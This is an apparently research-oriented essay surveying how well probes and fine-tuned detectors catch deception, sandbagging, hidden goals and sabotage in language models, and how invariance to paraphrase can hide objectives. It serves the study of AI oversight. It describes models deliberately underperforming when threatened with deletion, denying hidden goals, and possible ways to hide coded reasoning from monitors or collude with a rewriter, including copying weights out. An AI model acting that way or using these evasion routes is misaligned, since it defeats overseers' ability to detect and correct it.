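A confession is a useful test case because it resembles a cover-up in everything except its aim. Suppose a trading assistant has acted on an illegal tip. "I bought the shares because of the tip" and "I did not buy the shares because of the tip" share almost all their words, but the assistant would use the first to inform its manager and the second to mislead him. A probe that flags both statements shows excess invariance, because its output stays the same when the goal reverses. If the same probe does not flag an honest weather report, it also shows excess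 sensitivity, because the report differs from the confession only in subject.

Apollo Research trained another probe on role-play in which a character has a reason to lie. The probe separated deceptive replies well from honest ones but not from everyday ones. A test that used only one kind of honest text would not have shown this difference. A third probe, which reads the activations after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No", separated deceptive replies from everyday ones almost perfectly.

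Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of Apollo Research's probes on harder controls, which were honest examples that superficially resemble deception, including sarcasm, recitation and translation. Both probes often raised false alarms. Someone who says "Lovely weather" in a downpour says something false without trying to make anyone believe it, and a translator who faithfully renders a liar's words is being honest. Whether a detector should react to the translation depends on its purpose, as with the quoted instruction about Rosa's savings, but a detector of the model's own deception should not react to it.

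### Taking the written evidence away

If a system prompt tells a model to fail a test, or the model writes in its reasoning that it will fail on purpose, anyone who reads the transcript can see the intent. A probe is useful mainly when the transcript doesn't reveal the intent. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* compares these two situations for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias.

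When the researchers filtered out text that gave the behaviour away, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38. Developers of text-only monitors already apply such a filter as standard practice in their evaluations, so earlier comparisons may have favoured probes. The researchers also trained models to behave in these ways without ever mentioning it. On these models, the probes scored 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 without the filter, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. The sandbagging score is barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

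If a model has written down its plan, a monitor should use that plan, because it is excellent evidence of the model's goal. But we can infer little from a high score in such cases about how the probe will do when the plan is missing. The specially trained models are also an imperfect comparison, because training may have produced a habit of answering wrongly, with no intention behind it for the probe to find. The drop after filtering does not depend on those models, though, and it occurred in all three settings.

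### Truth, obedience and playing a part

A chat model's honest answers are usually its likelier ones and usually comply with its instructions, so a probe can also respond to likelihood or compliance, which are subtler cues than vocabulary. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces tests that separate honesty, likelihood and compliance.

The researchers first had three models play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The characters and the ordinary assistant each answered about 100 questions, which gave 8,916 responses after checking. The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says, even when the model is playing a character. Whether role-play can count as lying is disputed, but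 they argue that a falsehood can harm the user whoever the model is pretending to be.

Most of the earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B, but a probe could have scored perfectly just by recognising the system prompt, because the false answers always followed a character's prompt and the true ones always followed the assistant's. The researchers therefore placed both kinds of answer after the character's prompt. They also ran a further test, labelled the obedience test in the last column below, in which the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model answered either "(13)" or "[11]".

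| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
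| Simple facts, with some forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the probe ranks the answers backwards. In the obedience test, the first four probes in the table usually gave the wrong but obedient answer the higher honesty score. Such a probe could label a model honest when it lies on instruction and dishonest when it tells the truth against instructions. Of the earlier probes, only one scored above 0.5 on this test, and it ranked answers backwards on several of the others.

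One could defend the probes on the character test, but not on the obedience test, where nobody is playing a part and 7 + 6 is still 13. If the flat-earther's beliefs are the relevant ones, a probe that labels his statement "The Earth is flat" as true has made no mistake. Ghosh's truth probes also shifted with the persona.

The last row of the table shows a probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained themselves. Its training data included simple true and false statements, as well as questions for which the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. For those questions, the false answer was both the obedient and the likely one, so the probe could not rely on either property to identify the truth. The probe passes the obedience test, but the researchers designed the data for that purpose. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence that it detects truth, because the training data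 contained no characters. There may still be other false cues that nobody has found. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test and both of its companion tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on the characters.

### New kinds of lie

The tests so far all used fairly similar lies. The largest change is to test a detector on a kind of lie it was not trained on. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, on Anthropic's alignment blog. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings.

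To elicit a lie, the researchers asked a model a question neutrally, recorded its answer, and then asked again under pressure. In one setting, a model solves a chess puzzle correctly when the prompt says it is a strong player. When the prompt instead says the model will be deleted if it plays too well, it picks a worse move and insists that this is its final choice. In another setting, a model playing a family's publicist denies a criminal conviction. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidate lies, with access to the correct answers and other background, and removed borderline cases.

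The detectors in this study are fine-tuned language models rather than probes. Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models to answer the question "Did you lie?" about a transcript with a single letter. They trained on half of the lie types and tested on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained types but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on the new types, hardly better than asking a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and longer training didn't close the gap between trained and new types.

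Among the exceptions, a detector trained on one type of sycophancy did reasonably well on others. One trained to spot a model denying that it could handle ASCII pictures (images made of text characters) also did well on the chess puzzles, where the model again pretends to be less able than it is. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play, and detectors trained on other types of lie could hardly detect sandbagging. Hopkins and colleagues observe that surface similarity predicted success better than their own categories of lie did.

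#### From role-play to sandbagging

Probes have the same difficulty with sandbagging. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on Apollo Research's role-play examples and tested it on three other datasets. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets from a simulated case of insider trading, but 0.606 on sandbagging. A probe trained on the sandbagging examples scored 0.869, so the model's activations contained the information needed to detect it. Yoo and Skapars recovered part of that information by restricting the role-play probe to selected directions in activation space.

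The exact transfer score depends heavily on the probe's design, so a single score is weak evidence about what a model represents. Informal tests of the same transfer on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, gave AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 with activations from an earlier layer. For one of the five, a probe that averaged activations over the whole response scored 0.221, while one that averaged only the last four tokens scored 0.577. The role-play examples are free conversation and the sandbagging examples are multiple-choice answers, so changing the averaging rule can greatly change the mix of content and format the probe receives.

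#### Scores that run backwards

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) also reports reversed rankings. The researchers trained six types of probe for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and tested them on four kinds of lie. The probes did worst when the model falsely denied knowing how to carry out a hazardous task. On these lies, five of the six types scored between 0.12 and 0.19 at both depths tested. A probe trained on half of these examples and tested on the other half scored 0.94 or 0.95.

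A probe may score the denial as honest because it resembles a polite refusal, which safety training encourages, while the truthful answer shows that the model has dangerous knowledge. Moustafa and colleagues did not test this explanation. At the usual threshold of 0.5, these five probes caught at most 1% of the lies. Reversing the scores would help with this dataset, but an operator would need labelled examples of the new kind of lie to know that they needed reversing.

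More complicated probes did not solve the problem. One of the five could use interactions between pairs of activation values, but it averaged 0.42 across the four datasets, slightly below the 0.47 for logistic regression, the standard method of fitting a linear probe.

#### Were they lies at all?

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for their own result, and two of them cast doubt on the labels.

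They first suggest that a model may have no access to the reason for its answer. In one setting, they gave the model worked examples where a star marked the correct option, then put the star beside a wrong one. The model often chose the starred option and justified it with plausible facts about the subject. If the part of the model that writes the justification has no information about the star's influence, the model isn't hiding anything, and training can't teach it to report the star. Consistent with this, models did better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked about themselves. But this explanation applies mainly to detectors that rely on self-report. A probe could in principle detect the star's influence in activations that the model doesn't use when explaining its answer.

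Another possibility is that some of the supposed lies were reflexes. A stick insect misleads birds without planning to, and a model that is unsure of an answer may likewise switch to the user's opinion just because the question mentioned it. Smith and colleagues raised the same concern about the model that misleads Alice.

The third explanation is that pressure may change what the model believes, at least for the length of the conversation. A model playing a drug company's spokesperson may adopt the spokesperson's beliefs. Its denial of a safety problem would then be sincere in context, and a detector trained to call it a lie would learn to detect the change of context.

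The labels were hard to assign. GPT-5's review changed about a quarter of the labels overall, and 46% in a setting that tested whether models favour messages presented as their own. In a small check, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on eight of ten factual lies and seven of ten unfaithful explanations.

But random errors in the labels can't explain the whole failure, because they would also have lowered the scores on familiar lie types, which reached 0.95. Something in each setting must have predicted the labels consistently. If the labels for sycophancy really record agreement with the user, a detector can learn to recognise agreement almost perfectly, but this won't help it with a chess puzzle. The paper similarly concludes that, under each explanation, a detector can score well by learning the surface form of a setting.

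### Does varied training data help?

Kumar's result seems to conflict with that of Hopkins and colleagues. In one study, training on varied styles restored almost perfect detection, while in the other, training on several types of lie did not improve performance on new ones. Both studies used Gemma 3 models.

Kumar varied the style of the training examples but kept the same kind of deception in the test, whereas Hopkins and colleagues changed the kind of deception between training and testing. Kumar's probes also failed when tested on a different kind of deception, so the studies agree where they overlap. Training on varied styles taught the detectors to ignore style but not to recognise new kinds of deception.

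A small extension of the earlier toy probe shows why this is to be expected. Suppose the activations contain three features and the probe computes

score = w₁ × (false answer on instruction) + w₂ × (hidden ability) + w₃ × style

The designer trains the probe on models that give false answers on instruction, in many styles. Style no longer predicts the label, so training pushes w₃ towards zero. But if none of the training examples involves a hidden ability, the second feature is always zero and the data contain no information about w₂. Standard training methods then leave w₂ at or near zero, and the probe does not detect sandbagging. If some of the honest examples happen to include modest replies such as "I'm not able to do that", w₂ could even become negative, and the probe would rank sandbagging below honest answers. To change w₂, the designer would need to add examples of hidden ability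 rather than more styles.

Cho and colleagues found something similar with factual correctness. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other sets of questions. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, although a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The weight vectors of the two probes were almost at right angles (cosine similarity 0.08). When the researchers trained probes on several datasets together and tested them on one they had left out, the average rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models.

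Variety of content can therefore help. It may have helped more here because "correct" means much the same in every quiz, whereas flattering a user and deliberately losing a chess game may have little in common inside a model. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) concludes that organisations should design specialised probes for the threats they face.

#### A much larger dataset

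The most recent evidence is more favourable to general detectors. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples. They labelled each transcript by whether the model's last reply contains a statement the model believes to be false, regardless of intent. In nearly all the examples, the conversation itself shows that the statement is false.

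Most of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the reply may be true or false whether or not the first answer was. An honest admission of an earlier lie, the kind of confession that misled Apollo Research's probe, is labeled "honest" here. A probe trained on these data therefore can't succeed by detecting that the conversation is about deception or that a lie occurred earlier.

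The hardest test used models that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal, a setting in which Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both deny having the same goal, only one of which is lying. They removed the written reasoning so that both sets of transcripts had the same structure and the visible text could not give the answer away. Their largest probe, a small neural network that reads many tokens and six layers at once, separated the two sets of transcripts with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies at a 3% false positive rate, with a threshold set on the kind of data it had trained on. In another comparison, the probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.997 when distinguishing a model's hidden goal from goals it did not have.

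These comparisons support each other because each rules out an explanation the other leaves open. The text is the same in the comparison between two models, so a probe that responded only to wording would have failed it. A probe could still pass by picking up some general effect of the models' different training that has nothing to do with lying. The comparison within one model rules that out, although the text there differs because each denial names a different goal.

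The probes also did well at detecting sabotage. In simulated office and coding tasks where some agents pursued a hidden side task, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. However, the probes read activations at the agent's answer to a question asked after each step, and the wording of that question mattered. For one set of long tasks, it had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task", because less specific questions led to false alarms.

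The study used more kinds of example than earlier ones, but also many more examples and larger probes, so it is hard to say how much of its success is due to variety. More training data gave better results, but each of the smaller training sets drew equally on all 28 families, so that experiment measured the effect of quantity, not variety. The follow-up question may also have made the task easier by turning many kinds of lie into one, a false answer to a direct question. But a follow-up question can't be enough by itself, since the follow-up probe that Moustafa and colleagues tested scored no higher than 0.55 on any of their four datasets.

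This kind of detector can show whether a model is lying about a goal, but only if someone asks the model about that goal. If the question names the wrong goal, the model can truthfully deny having it, and the probe should correctly classify the answer as honest.

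## How can too much invariance hide an objective?

If a probe fails on pirate slang, its designer will want it to ignore more of the variation between texts. But a probe that ignores too much has excess invariance and can miss a harmful objective. Image classification researchers met this problem first. They had spent years working on classifiers' excess sensitivity to changes too small for people to notice, and the usual remedy turned out to make classifiers ignore changes that matter.

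### Different pictures with the same scores

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, asked how much of an image they could change without changing a classifier's output. Ordinary networks discard information when they classify an image, so they built one that discards nothing. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, and running it backwards recovers the image exactly. Part of the list holds the class scores, one for each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The classification depends only on these scores, and the remaining numbers hold everything else about the image.

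The researchers combined the class scores of one photograph with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first. They could pair almost any content with any set of scores. The network's error rate was 29.5%, comparable to the 28.7% and 30.4% of two widely used classifiers. A conventional network had the same weakness, though its scores matched only approximately.

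Jacobsen and colleagues put much of the blame on the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Most classifiers use cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability. Write y for the label, s for the class scores and n for the remaining numbers. The information that an image carries about its label is then

I(y; image) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s)

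where I(y; s) is what the scores reveal about the label, and I(y; n | s) is what the other numbers add for someone who already knows the scores. Cross-entropy rewards the network for increasing the first term. If one easy feature is enough to predict every training label, the second term is zero and the network has no reason to use anything else. The unused numbers can still hold a second copy of the class information. In fact, a separate classifier trained on those numbers predicted the label even better than the class scores did.

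To demonstrate this, the researchers added one pixel to images of handwritten digits, and the pixel's position indicated the digit. Their network made no errors in training, but when they removed the pixel, it got 57% of the digits wrong. It had learned to ignore the shape of the digit. They then changed the loss so that the network also had to make the label unpredictable from its outputs other than the class scores, which pushes class information into those scores. The error rate without the pixel fell to 35%.

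In the lie-detector tests by von Klinski and colleagues, the character's system prompt could be a cue like the pixel. A probe that relies on such a cue may miss information about the model's intentions, even if the activations contain it.

### Stability within a fixed distance

Those networks ignored the shape of a digit without anyone intending it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies invariance that designers build in deliberately. To stop tiny changes from fooling a classifier, a designer picks a distance ε and trains the classifier to give the same answer for every image within ε of a training image. The distance might be the number of altered pixels or the largest change in any one pixel's brightness.

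This only makes sense if images within ε of each other show the same thing. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgement if, for every image, all images of the same class are closer to it than any image of another class. Simple distances aren't aligned. Moving a handwritten 3 slightly to the left changes many pixels, but the researchers turned a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20.

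Suppose the nearest image of a different digit is at distance 20 from a given image, and another image of the same digit is at distance 60. If ε is below 20, nothing in the training stops the classifier from changing its answer for the image at 60. If ε is 20 or more, the classifier has to give two different digits the same answer, so no choice of ε rules out both faults.

The researchers prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the original classification task. This is because, with an aligned distance, one labelled example of each digit would be enough to classify every other image perfectly, by giving it the label of the nearest example. A designer therefore can't expect to get the right distance first and then build the classifier from it.

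#### Asking people what they see

The researchers then altered images of digits, keeping the changes within distances that designers commonly use. They asked 40 people to label 100 images each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1.

| Permitted change | Who made it | Images that became a new digit |
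|---|---|---|
| A small number of pixels (26 on average when successful) | Program | 55% |
| Any pixel, by up to 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| Any pixel, by up to 0.3 | Person | 26% |
| Any pixel, by up to 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| Any pixel, by up to 0.4 | Person | 88% |

One of the classifiers they tested was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct answer for at least 87% of test images when each pixel changed by up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that distance, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched what people now saw only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, its answers matched people's 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but it assumed that the correct answer never changes within that distance.

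Classifiers trained to be stable over larger distances agreed with people less often on images whose digit had changed. Even those trained for distances below 0.1 did worse than a classifier with no such training. Ordinary test scores don't show this because a tidy dataset contains clues that are stable but misleading. In this dataset, for instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

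These experiments all used handwritten digits, because in 2020 nobody could train a classifier to be very stable on more complicated images. But the argument about distances doesn't depend on images.

### From pixels to sentences

The instruction "Keep the logs from being deleted" differs by one word from "Keep the logs being deleted", which is clumsy English for "go on deleting the logs". A simple measure of overlap divides the number of words two sentences share by the number of distinct words in the two together. These sentences share five words out of six, so their overlap is 0.83 and their distance is 1 − 0.83 = 0.17. "Make sure nobody erases the records" has the same goal as the first instruction but shares only "the" with it, one word out of 11, so the distance is 0.91.

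A designer might require the same verdict for all texts within some distance r. Covering the paraphrase takes an r of at least 0.91, which also covers the reversed instruction. Setting r to 0.1 excludes both, but only because the sentences are so short. In a prompt with 400 different words, deleting "from" gives a prompt at a distance of 1/400, or 0.0025, from the original, and the distance is zero if the word occurs elsewhere. A detector that satisfied the rule would have to give the same verdict on an agent told to protect the logs and an agent told to delete them.

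#### Does an embedding solve the problem?

Counting words is crude, and most systems instead compare embeddings, which are vectors that a language model computes to summarise whole texts. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two embeddings point the same way, with a maximum of 1. Embedding models learn largely from the contexts in which words occur, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives this as the reason why "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have similar embeddings. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about research grants, one with "may be" and the other with "may very well be", have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises it to 0.98.

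Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a safety check of this kind that was already in use. The check compares an instruction with a rewritten version and raises an alarm if their similarity falls below 0.60. It caught none of the 56 rewrites that broke the meaning. For example, "Withhold the study drug" became "Administer the study drug" with a similarity of 0.9608. The lowest score among the 56 was 0.832, far above the threshold, but raising the threshold would hardly have helped, because the 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, well within the range of the harmful ones. Even a threshold tuned on the test data did little better than guessing. The check was worst at detecting changes from "must" to "should" and changes in quantities.

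The same study also found evidence that embeddings can still be useful. Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that had equal word overlap with the original, and the two best of nine embedding set-ups separated them with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90. The test was small, with ten pairs of each kind per task, but it suggests that some embeddings do represent the reversal and that plain distance is a poor way to detect it. A probe trained on reversed pairs could in principle do better, because it can give more weight to the directions that change when a goal reverses.

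#### What synonym training does to antonyms

*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) tested whether making a model invariant to one kind of change makes it less sensitive to others. The researchers trained two language classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and randomly swapped words for synonyms during training to make their answers stable. Attempts to change BERT's answer with synonyms then succeeded 11% of the time, down from 36%. But swapping a word for its antonym, which should change the answer, failed to do so more often. That failure rate rose from 56% to 63% for BERT and from 56% to 67% for RoBERTa.

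In one example, a classifier correctly labels "Employers have continued to operate motor vehicles" as following from a sentence about employers who are still driving. It is just as confident in that label when "employers" is changed to "employee". A goal detector that made a similar error could miss a change in whom the model is working for.

Chen and colleagues found no significant trade-off between synonyms and negation on this task, though they did find one when the task was to spot duplicate questions. Their labels came from an automatic procedure, and some antonym swaps will have left the correct answer unchanged. When they trained BERT on synonyms and antonyms together, it missed only 34% of the antonym swaps, but synonyms changed its answer 26% of the time. The combined training made BERT more sensitive to antonyms and less stable under synonyms.

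The designer of a goal detector should therefore list the kinds of change to ignore, such as translation or a new layout, instead of setting a radius within which every change is ignored. As with the digits, a distance measure that always put texts with the same goal closer together than texts with different goals would already be a goal detector.

### When the wording carries the information

A detector that captured the meaning of every sentence perfectly would avoid all the mistakes so far, because the opposite goals also had opposite meanings. But wording can carry information that isn't part of the meaning, and a detector that uses only meaning will miss it.

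Cloud and colleagues discovered an example in 2025, now known as subliminal learning. A language model (the teacher) received a system prompt saying that it loved owls and then wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out references to the trait and trained a second copy of the model (the student) on the numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers trained to be broadly misaligned also passed on their misalignment through numbers.

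Gisler and colleagues used paraphrases instead of numbers. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins and had it faithfully reword 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as "The software update greatly improved system performance." A second model scored each paraphrase for accuracy, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less or contained words related to dolphins. They then trained one student on 10,000 of these paraphrases and another on paraphrases by a teacher without the dolphin prompt.

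The first student preferred dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the second. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, below 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. The effect was about as strong when the sentences insulted the animal. A student trained on rewordings of statements such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures" still preferred dolphins 18.1 points more often.

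Someone comparing the two teachers' paraphrases would find the same statements about software and microscopes in both sets, but only one set passes on a preference. A detector that is fully invariant to paraphrase must treat the sets alike, so it would miss this difference. Gisler and colleagues can't exclude slight differences in meaning, because no human checked the whole collection, but a second model that rechecked the paraphrases of neutral sentences rejected only about 2% of them.

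#### How numbers can carry a preference

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) traced the effect to the activations. A prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in roughly the same direction whatever the teacher is writing about, which slightly changes the numbers or words it chooses. A student that learns to imitate those choices acquires a similar shift, which produces the preference when someone asks about animals. When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the data, nearly all of the effect disappeared. They found the same mechanism in data made of paraphrases.

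A detector that reads activations may find a preference in the model that wrote a text even when nobody can find it in the text itself. But training the detector to give paraphrases the same score can teach it to ignore that preference. Suppose a dolphin-loving teacher model wrote one paraphrase and a neutral teacher wrote the other. If the detector reads each writer's activations, the training penalises it for detecting the difference in their preferences. A pair is therefore safe to use only if both writers had the same goal, however closely the meanings match.

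#### How common is it?

The effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it in models trained with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for medium-sized additions and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one set-up, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 12.9% when the test used none. The usual rate was 8.9%.

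These experiments show that texts with the same meaning can have different effects, which matters most where one model's output becomes another's training data. They don't show that every paraphrase from a biased model is dangerous. Each student needed thousands of examples, and a single reworded sentence probably has almost no effect.

### Does a model's reasoning survive a paraphrase?

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, people can monitor the steps for signs of a bad plan. But the model could in theory use its choice of words as a code to pass itself information that no reader would notice. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) discusses a test for this. After every step, or every few steps, a second system rewrites the reasoning to keep only what people can understand, and the model continues from the rewritten version.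 A thorough rewriter might even replace an unexplained 20-digit number with a random one.

This test checks the model's own invariance, meaning whether it behaves and performs as before when its reasoning is reworded. If it does, it probably didn't need any code hidden in the wording, and a detector that reads only the meaning of the reasoning misses little that the model relied on. If its performance drops, it may have been using something in the wording. A drop can also have an innocent cause, because rewording tends to remove expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "perhaps", which may help a model reason.

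Sheffield and colleagues don't make this test part of their main proposal, and they list several ways in which a model could pass it and still hide something:

- The code might lie in the meanings themselves, with "good" standing for "bad". Rewording would preserve it. They think that a model is unlikely to stumble on an elaborate code of this sort.
- If the rewriting is infrequent, the model can reason in code in between and then state the result in plain words. The rewriter destroys the hidden steps but keeps what came out of them.
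- A weak rewriter may overlook the code, while a strong one, such as a copy of the same model, may share its aims and cooperate with it.
- Developers could train a small model to pack arbitrary data into sentences that survive rewording. The text would then be stable but have nothing to do with the model's actual reasoning.

The test might also miss a model that used a code only once, for something as serious as copying its own weights to an outside computer. It is better suited to sabotage that has to happen many times. If a model has to think carefully to spoil each of many research papers, someone can rerun a sample with the reasoning rewritten and see whether the results differ.

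Sheffield and colleagues also recommend sometimes reading the original reasoning, because it may include something true and revealing that the task didn't require, and a rewriter might cut it. A detector that receives only cleaned-up text could miss this information too.

### A second detector for the wording

One can accept all of this and still defend paraphrase invariance. If an agent is instructed to move money into Rosa's account, the wording of the instruction shouldn't affect a detector of stated goals. On this view, hidden information is a separate problem that calls for a second detector to check the wording.

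The best test of this idea so far comes from Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. Their method tries to recover the teacher's secret prompt from the data alone. Suppose the teacher wrote its answers under a prompt s\*, and we measure how badly the same model predicts those answers under some other prompt s. On average,

loss(s) = constant + D(s\*, s)

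where D measures how much the model's answers under the two prompts differ in probability. D is zero if s is the true prompt and, under mild assumptions, positive for every other prompt. The prompt that predicts the data best is therefore the one that produced them.

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the method first adjusts 128 vectors, used in place of the prompt's words, to make the data as predictable as possible. It then has the model put those vectors into words and builds a prompt sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that predict the data best. The method named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences from teachers that preferred one of four animals. When Hu and colleagues instead showed GPT-5.4-mini examples of the data and had it propose prompts over many rounds, it never named the animal. Its best prompt for the cat data described a strict solver of number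 puzzles.

The method also worked on data that failed to change the student, so it can warn of a trait before any training. This is useful because, as *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out, existing ways to prevent such transfer require knowing the trait in advance. Hu and colleagues also tested the method on real preference data (pairs of answers labelled with the better one), after selecting examples that favoured flattery or malice. For almost every model they tried, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that revealed the trait. On randomly chosen data, the prompts were almost always bland.

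Results were worse when the researchers created the teacher's preference by altering its activations directly instead of prompting it. In about a third of those runs, the search found a prompt that named the animal, then replaced it with a more general one that fitted the data better. An objective a model acquired through training may resemble this case more than it resembles a prompted preference, because there may be no short sentence that describes it exactly.

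The choice of model used for detection also matters. Blank and colleagues found that a direction taken from one model helped to predict text generated by that same model, but that directions from OLMo, an open model, made numbers generated by another model, Qwen, harder to predict. A company that screens data from an outside supplier may not have access to the model that generated them. Alternatively, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that comparing the student model's activations before and after training can reveal the implanted behaviour, though this requires training the student first.

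The defence of paraphrase invariance therefore holds up fairly well for training data, provided that the second detector has access to the right model and thousands of examples. It is much weaker for a single conversation or chain of reasoning, where there is far less text and nobody has shown that a comparable method works. Running two detectors also increases the total number of false alarms.

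## Which invariances does a detector have that nobody chose?

The invariances discussed so far come from designers' rules and training data. A detector has others before training begins, because it reduces thousands of numbers to a single score, and many different sets of numbers give the same score. The designer may never have thought about which sets do.

### Blind directions

A linear probe with weights w = (3, 4, 0) and no bias gives the activations (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 9) the same score, 3 + 4 = 7, because its third weight is zero. If the third number represents whom the model is working for, the probe will miss a change in it, however large. Making every weight non-zero wouldn't solve the problem, because changes to different numbers can cancel out. The activation (5, −2, 0), for example, also scores 7. In general, adding a vector v to an activation leaves the score unchanged whenever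 w·v = 0, and any such v is a blind direction. With three numbers, the blind directions of one probe fill a plane. In the open model Qwen-2.5-7B (Qwen-7B from here on), they fill 3,583 of the 3,584 dimensions.

Adding probes reduces the blindness. If a second probe has weights (0, 1, 1), only multiples of (4, −3, 3) leave both scores unchanged. A third probe with weights (6, 8, 0) would add nothing, because its score is always double that of the first. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, define the blind directions of a whole set of probes V as

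K(V) = all directions v for which w·v = 0 for every probe w in V.

They then treat two activations as equivalent if they differ only by a direction in K(V), so that every probe in the set gives them the same score. This leaves only the part of the activation that affects the scores. Their main set has 11 probes for Qwen-7B, so the scores depend on at most 11 dimensions and are unaffected by at least 3,573.

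Insensitivity to a direction is useful if the model uses that direction for style, and designers sometimes remove a direction on purpose. But a probe barely responds to most directions by default. If a change of goal moved the activations in a random direction, the cosine similarity between that direction and the probe's direction w would typically be about 1/√3584, or 0.017. The change would then alter the score by less than 2% as much as an equally large movement along w. Directions in real models aren't random, but even two probes for the same property can be nearly insensitive to each other's directions, as Cho and colleagues' correctness probes were.

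A small neural network used as a probe gives the same score to many different activations, as any continuous function from thousands of numbers to one number must. This is true even though its score may vary along every straight line in activation space.

Linear probes also can't represent some features. Lee and Kondor give the example of policy errors, in which a model either complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Let r be 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and let c be 1 if the model complies and −1 if it refuses. As values of (r, c), the errors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the correct responses are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs average (0, 0), so any linear score has the same average over both pairs and can't rank both errors above both correct responses. The product r × c does separate them, since it is 1 for both errors and −1 for both correct responses.

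Lee and Kondor tested this on Qwen-7B by training one probe for risky requests and one for refusals, then combining the two scores. A linear combination detected policy errors with an AUROC of 0.906, and one that included products of the scores reached 0.974. The linear combination probably did so well because the four cases (risky or not, refused or not) weren't equally common.

### From many tokens to one score

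Pooling is the designer's rule for combining a text's tokens into one score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three rules in current use: read only the last token, average the scores of all tokens, or take a weighted average with learned weights (attention pooling). McKenzie and colleagues also tried the highest single score and the highest average over a window of adjacent tokens.

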